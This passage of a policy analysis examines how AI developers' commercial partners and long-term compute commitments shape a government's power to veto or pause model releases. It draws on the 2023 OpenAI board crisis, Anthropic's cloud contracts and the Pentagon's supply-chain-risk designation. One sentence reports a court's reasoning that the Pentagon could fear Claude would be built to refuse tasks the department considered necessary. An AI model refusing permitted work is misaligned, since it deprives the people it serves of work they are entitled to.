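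The licence matters most for a safety veto. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release by OpenAI, but if Microsoft already has the model, someone also has to stop Microsoft from offering it. The companies said in 2025 that safety guardrails would apply to Microsoft's rights over the most advanced future models, but they did not publish the guardrails or explain who would enforce them. A government that negotiated a veto with OpenAI alone would also need a way to stop Microsoft from offering the model.

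Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest $20 billion more, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon's non-voting stake can't exceed 12 percent. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and must pay any shortfall. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching computing capacity milestones. A pause that delayed new capacity could therefore delay the next instalment.

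Google's terms look similar. Anthropic must spend at least $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033, and Google may provide $20 billion in financing, according to a Fortune report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also had an option to buy up to $10 billion more Anthropic stock when the company listed.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through their clouds. The three companies could therefore hurt Anthropic as resellers as well as suppliers, for example by promoting their own models to the same customers.

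Firm contracts also protect Anthropic. Broadcom can't cancel its equipment leases to Anthropic unless Anthropic defaults, so it couldn't take back the machines just because it disliked a cautious decision. A supplier has more influence through what it hasn't yet promised, such as extra capacity or a new investment.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A valid legal power can achieve little when a commercial partner offers the staff other jobs, as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit found in November 2023. On Friday, November 17, they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were entitled to do this because the nonprofit controlled the business and investors in the business had no votes. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news just before the public did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,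 resigned the same day.

Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed a new interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all the employees. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Nadella told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", which the FTC quotes in its discussion of licences.

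Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left. The board had reversed its decision in five days, although nobody had outvoted it or sued it.

OpenAI's employees probably had other reasons to threaten to leave besides Microsoft's offer. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many also thought the board had treated Altman badly or failed to explain itself. But the offer let them threaten to leave together and carry on with the same work. Without it, they would have had to find new jobs separately, at companies with no rights to OpenAI's technology.

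WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion when it dismissed Sam Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The crisis is good evidence about who had power at OpenAI. But the dispute wasn't about withholding a particular model, so it doesn't show how staff would react if someone blocked one because it was dangerous, and some of them might support the decision.

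### What a government could do that the board could not

A government veto over a release is harder to reverse than the dismissal of a chief executive, because the model stays unreleased at the company even if its staff leave. But if they join a partner that has a licence to the model and enough computing power to run it, they could finish the work there, and a golden share in the first company would not bind the partner. The government would then be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

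It would be better to restrict the model, through the licence condition suggested for the draft safety veto, than to make partners promise not to hire the company's staff during a dispute. A no-hire promise would punish employees for a disagreement between their employer and the government, and it could break competition law.

As a lawmaker and regulator, a government has powers that no charity's board has. It can apply a rule to Microsoft as well as OpenAI, so moving the staff and the model to Microsoft would not avoid the rule. It is also a customer of the large cloud providers, and it can investigate them or withhold approvals they need. A company's employees also can't force a government to resign by threatening to leave the company.

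The government might still change its mind. If a leading AI company and its share price were collapsing, investors, voters and the armed forces could put pressure on the president within days. Some researchers could also move abroad, although the data centres would be harder to move. A government can reduce this risk by explaining its decision, since OpenAI's board lost much of its support by saying so little. The draft safety veto would need written reasons for legal purposes, and these could also persuade some of the company's staff that the objection was sound.

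### How commitments raise the price of a pause

The largest AI developers have committed to years of payments for computing power, so a pause would cost them more than it would cost a company that pays only for what it uses. Reuters described these commitments in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, carried by CNA and based on a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

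| Partner | Amount in the draft | Can Anthropic stop paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Largely not, unless there is a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | No; it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only after a material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Only after a material breach by Microsoft |
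| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion by the end of 2029 | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not stated |

The first four amounts add up to $413.7 billion, which accounts for the 80 percent.

Anthropic's commitments had grown by November 18, when it priced its shares and its registration with the US securities regulator took effect (Anthropic (2026)). BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO* puts them at more than $70 billion over the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. These figures include leases and don't separate fixed payments from those Anthropic could cancel, so the 80 percent may no longer hold. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* also warns against treating the draft's $518 billion and the later totals as interchangeable, because they count different things.

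If Anthropic paused for three months, its computing bill for those months would be $17.5 billion, at a rate of $70 billion a year. Ending the cancellable contracts would hardly reduce that bill, because they require 90 days' notice, which is about as long as the pause.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in early 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If two-thirds of the new bill is for such work, pausing it would free capacity worth about $11.7 billion. A complete pause would also withdraw the models that customers already use, and Anthropic would lose its revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited by thezvi.

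| Three-month pause | If Anthropic paid only for what it used | With the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | Saves $11.7 billion | Saves nothing |
| All models | Loses $16.8 billion in revenue, saves $17.5 billion | Loses $16.8 billion in revenue, saves nothing |

Anthropic owes the $17.5 billion whether or not it pauses, so the money isn't a cost of the pause. The commitments still make a pause more expensive, because Anthropic can't cut that spending to offset lost revenue. The example leaves out salaries, the fees Anthropic pays to resellers, and customers who never come back.

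Anthropic could reduce the waste by using the idle machines for other work. If a pause frees a fraction *u* of the capacity that a bill *F* pays for, and the company finds other work for a fraction *r* of that, it spends *u*(1 − *r*)*F* on idle machines. If it redirected half the research capacity, the machines still idle would cost about $5.8 billion. Anthropic has had more customers than it could serve, so a pause limited to training might increase its revenue for a while. It could also use some of the machines for safety research.

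The cost of a pause also depends on how the contracts are worded. If Amazon measures Anthropic's spending only in 2036, Anthropic can make up for a quarter of low spending later, and the pause triggers no penalty. If Amazon measures it every year, Anthropic has much less time to catch up.

Anthropic could afford the pause. The $131.7 billion it had in June would cover the computing bill for seven and a half such quarters with no revenue, and the company has since raised more. But the bill will increase. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, or about $26 billion a quarter, once the suppliers deliver the equipment.

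An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that these commitments give a company a strong incentive not to pause, even when its own safety researchers recommend it. The article proposes that Congress license AI developers and include a power to pause training or deployment that no such contract can override. The law would need to settle who pays for machines left idle during a pause. If it only excused the developer from paying, cloud providers and lenders would bear the loss and charge more for future contracts.

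A less drastic answer is a clause that suspends or reduces payments while a safety order is in force and requires the supplier to offer the capacity to others. The provider that told the FTC it could resell its partner's capacity evidently thought it could recover much of its money this way. The clause would work best if only one company paused. If every developer had to pause, none would lose customers to the others, but they would also have little reason to rent each other's idle machines. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down on its own, so an industry-wide pause would still suit it better.

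### Why Nippon Steel accepted a veto

Partners can also help a government get what it wants. Nippon Steel agreed to the golden share in US Steel because it wanted to complete its nearly $15 billion purchase of the company. President Trump at first vowed to block the deal, as Biden had done. PublicSource reports that the possibility of a permanent block forced Nippon Steel to improve its offer. The company promised more investment in US Steel's plants and added the government's veto. If the deal had failed, Nippon Steel would also have owed US Steel a $565 million fee.

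Nippon Steel could deliver what it promised because it was buying all of US Steel's ordinary shares, which would leave no other shareholders to object to the veto. Its incentive to cooperate was strongest before the purchase closed, so the government needed the terms in writing by then.

The US government could try the same with a foreign company that wanted a large stake in an AI developer. The government has less leverage when the partner is American, because the foreign investment committee has no authority over the deal. Competition regulators can challenge a merger only on the grounds that it harms competition, so a court might reject a settlement that gave the government a veto over model releases.

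### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to use its contractors to put pressure on Anthropic. The two sides had been negotiating over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. At a meeting in late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to either use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security or label it a supply chain risk if it did not give way, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

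After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal letters followed within a week and relied on two different laws.

Hegseth's announcement reached far beyond the Pentagon's own contract with Anthropic, which was worth up to $200 million. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, and 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or about $7.8 billion, came through them in the first half of the year. Read literally, the ban would also have stopped them from selling Anthropic computing power. A government that can make suppliers choose between itself and a developer has much more influence over the developer than its own purchases would give it.

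Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public and had misunderstood how its technology works (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*).
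- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority thought that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. It did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

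The designation that survived is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude. Contractors that rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

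On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

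Anthropic didn't give in to the pressure, and its largest partners stayed. Its spending commitments to Google and Amazon began in April and May 2026, soon after the designation. Judge Lin's early order probably helped by letting partners wait for the courts to decide whether the ban was lawful. Without it, they might have had to leave before that decision.

The Pentagon used this pressure against restrictions that Anthropic had adopted for safety and privacy. It made the serious argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys. But MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials told the appeals court its ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. A government could enforce a safety order the same way, by telling contractors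 to avoid a developer that ignored it. Partners who feared losing military contracts would respond to either demand in much the same way.

### When a partner will support an objection

A partner may have its own reasons to want a dangerous model held back. If the model harms customers who use it through the partner's cloud, they may sue the partner or take their business elsewhere. The partner's own systems are also at risk because they host the model. Its security staff may know more about those systems than any government inspector does.

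But a partner that cares about safety may still put being first ahead of it. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint board to review the safety of new models before either company deployed them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft confirmed this to the *New York Times* in 2024.

A rough calculation shows what pulls a partner each way. Let *g* be the profit it would lose from a delay, *p* the probability that an immediate release causes a serious accident, and *L* the partner's own loss in that case. Let *q* be the probability that the government punishes a partner for ignoring its objection, and *K* the cost of the punishment. A partner that cares only about money will support the delay if

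*pL* + *qK* > *g*.

Suppose the delay would cost the partner $500 million and an accident would cost it $10 billion. With no threat of punishment, the partner supports the delay only if the risk of an accident is above 5 percent. A 30 percent chance of being punished with the loss of government contracts worth $1 billion in profit lowers that threshold to 2 percent. The formula leaves out the public's losses, so a partner may oppose a delay that is clearly worthwhile for everyone else. Liability rules that made the partner pay for more of the harm would increase *L* and bring its interests closer to the public's.

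If a developer owes a supplier the same payments during a pause, the pause is harder for the developer but easier for the supplier to accept. The supplier has little reason to take sides and may even earn extra by reselling the idle capacity. A partner that takes a share of revenue, or sells products built on the model, loses money as soon as the pause begins and is more likely to lobby against the government.

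A commercial partner needs the means as well as a motive to undermine a government's objection. Microsoft had the means in November 2023 because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology, computing power, and enough money to hire nearly all of OpenAI's staff. A supplier without a licence could offer the same jobs, but the new team would have to rebuild the model, which would give the government time to act.

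A government could deal with the licence before any dispute starts by requiring the partner to accept the veto in writing in exchange for something it wants, such as a large contract to provide cloud services to government agencies. The partner would have less reason to accept the veto once it had the contract, or once the model at issue was ready to sell.
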